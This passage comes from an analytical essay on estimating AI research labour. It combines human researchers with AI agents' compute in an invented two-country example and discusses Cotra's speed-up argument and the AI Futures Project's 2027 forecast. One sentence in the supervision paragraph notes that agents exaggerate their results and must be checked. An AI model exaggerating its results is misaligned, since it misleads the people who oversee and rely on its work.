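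METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible because Epoch AI left the models to work alone, while Anthropic's researchers choose the problems, discard bad results and give the model the tasks it does well. A model that can't run a project can still make the people running it much faster. An analyst therefore has to include both people and AI in the same estimate.

### People plus AI

The simplest way to combine them is

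L = H + p × C

where L is research labour, H is the number of researchers, C is the compute set aside for AI agents, and p is the number of researchers whose work one unit of that compute can do. Better models raise p, and more chips raise C. In this invented example, country A has 1,000 researchers and 50 units of compute for agents, while country B has 2,000 researchers and 10 units.

| Researchers' work done by one unit of compute | Country A's labour | Country B's labour |
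|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 10 | 1,500 | 2,100 |
| 40 | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| 80 | 5,000 | 2,800 |

Country B always has twice as many researchers as country A. Country A overtakes it in labour once a unit of compute does the work of 25 people, even though neither country has added researchers or chips. In the bottom row, missing 200 of country A's researchers would change its total by only 4 per cent, while getting p wrong by a factor of two would change it by 40 per cent.

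The formula leaves out duplicated work and supervision. Agents exaggerate their results, so someone has to check them. If each person could direct and check at most three AI researchers, country A's total would stop at 4,000, and hiring people would matter again.

Extra labour raises research effort less than proportionally, because research also needs compute for experiments. Suppose labour and compute for experiments have equal weight in the production function, with an elasticity of substitution of 1. If AI triples a rival's labour and its compute for experiments stays the same, its research effort rises about 1.7-fold. In the earlier invented forecast, that increase from 2025 onwards would bring the date forward from early 2030 to mid-2028, but an analyst tracking only the number of researchers would see no reason to change it.

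One can also work backwards from faster progress to labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, did this for Anthropic. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Her argument has three steps:

1. Models improve through more training compute and through better methods. If only the methods speed up, they have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double overall progress. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
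2. Better methods need both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour increases, it has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more labour still, perhaps 10 times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about 12 times, which fits, though people are poor judges of how much a tool helps them. Other estimates of the labour needed to double progress differ widely. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses about 5 times, puts the figure in the AI Futures Project's model at around 8, and quotes an Anthropic estimate that implies about 40.

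The answer depends just as much on which METR figure one starts from. The 2.5 to 3 in Cotra's first step follows if training compute normally supplies a third to a half of progress. With the same assumption and a speed-up of 1.4 instead of 2, the first two steps give only 2.6 to 3.2 times the labour. Someone who knew exactly how many researchers Anthropic employed could therefore still misjudge its research labour by a factor of ten.

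### The AI Futures Project's forecast

On November 10, 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the "AI 2027" scenario, moved its forecasts much earlier. In its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, all the authors consider it likely that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Before the update, the author who expected it soonest had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029. The authors now put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

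Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. This matters because the speed-up can compound. In most of the cases so far, analysts could treat research effort as something a government or company decided, and capability as the result. Once AI does research, capability also raises effort. If p in the example doubled every year from 10 to 80, country A's labour would grow by 33 per cent, then 50, then 67, with the same people and chips. A forecast that assumes steady growth in effort would underestimate it by more each year.

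The forecast depends heavily on that one estimate. If the true speed-up is nearer 1.4 than 2, or came mostly from something other than AI, there is much less to compound. Ideas could also become harder to find faster than AI labour grows. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted that analysis as well. The evidence for acceleration is better than the evidence for any particular year. Epoch AI's test is a reason to doubt that AI will replace the best researchers as soon as 2027, although it used models that are no longer the newest.

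The forecast is also about the leading companies, which are American, and gives no date for a rival state. A Chinese developer with a fifth of the compute could run far fewer agents of the same quality, much like country B. If AI comes to do most of the research, China's many graduates will matter less in a forecast and its shortage of chips will matter more. Chinese developers could still benefit from faster American research by distilling the models it produces, at least those that the American companies release.

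### What an outside analyst can still observe

The number of researchers is still worth estimating, because people choose the problems and check the results. The analyst also needs C and p. Chip purchases, data centres and electricity use set an upper limit on C, but most of a developer's compute may go to training, experiments or customers. Listed companies' accounts can help an analyst estimate how compute is divided among these uses. The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax are listed in Hong Kong and must publish accounts, so an analyst can track how their spending on compute changes relative to their spending on staff.

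To estimate p, the analyst can give a rival's released model a test like Epoch AI's and compare the cost of the work it completes with a researcher's pay. The result is a lower bound, since the rival may be using a better model internally. A rise in the number of models or experiments a company publishes per employee would be another sign of automation, though it could also come from better equipment. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, which reports on an expert workshop held in July 2025, discusses what new evidence could show how far automation will go.

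Access to a laboratory would help much more, but it would not remove the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considers it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic's own August report had not reached that conclusion, although both organisations used the company's internal data.
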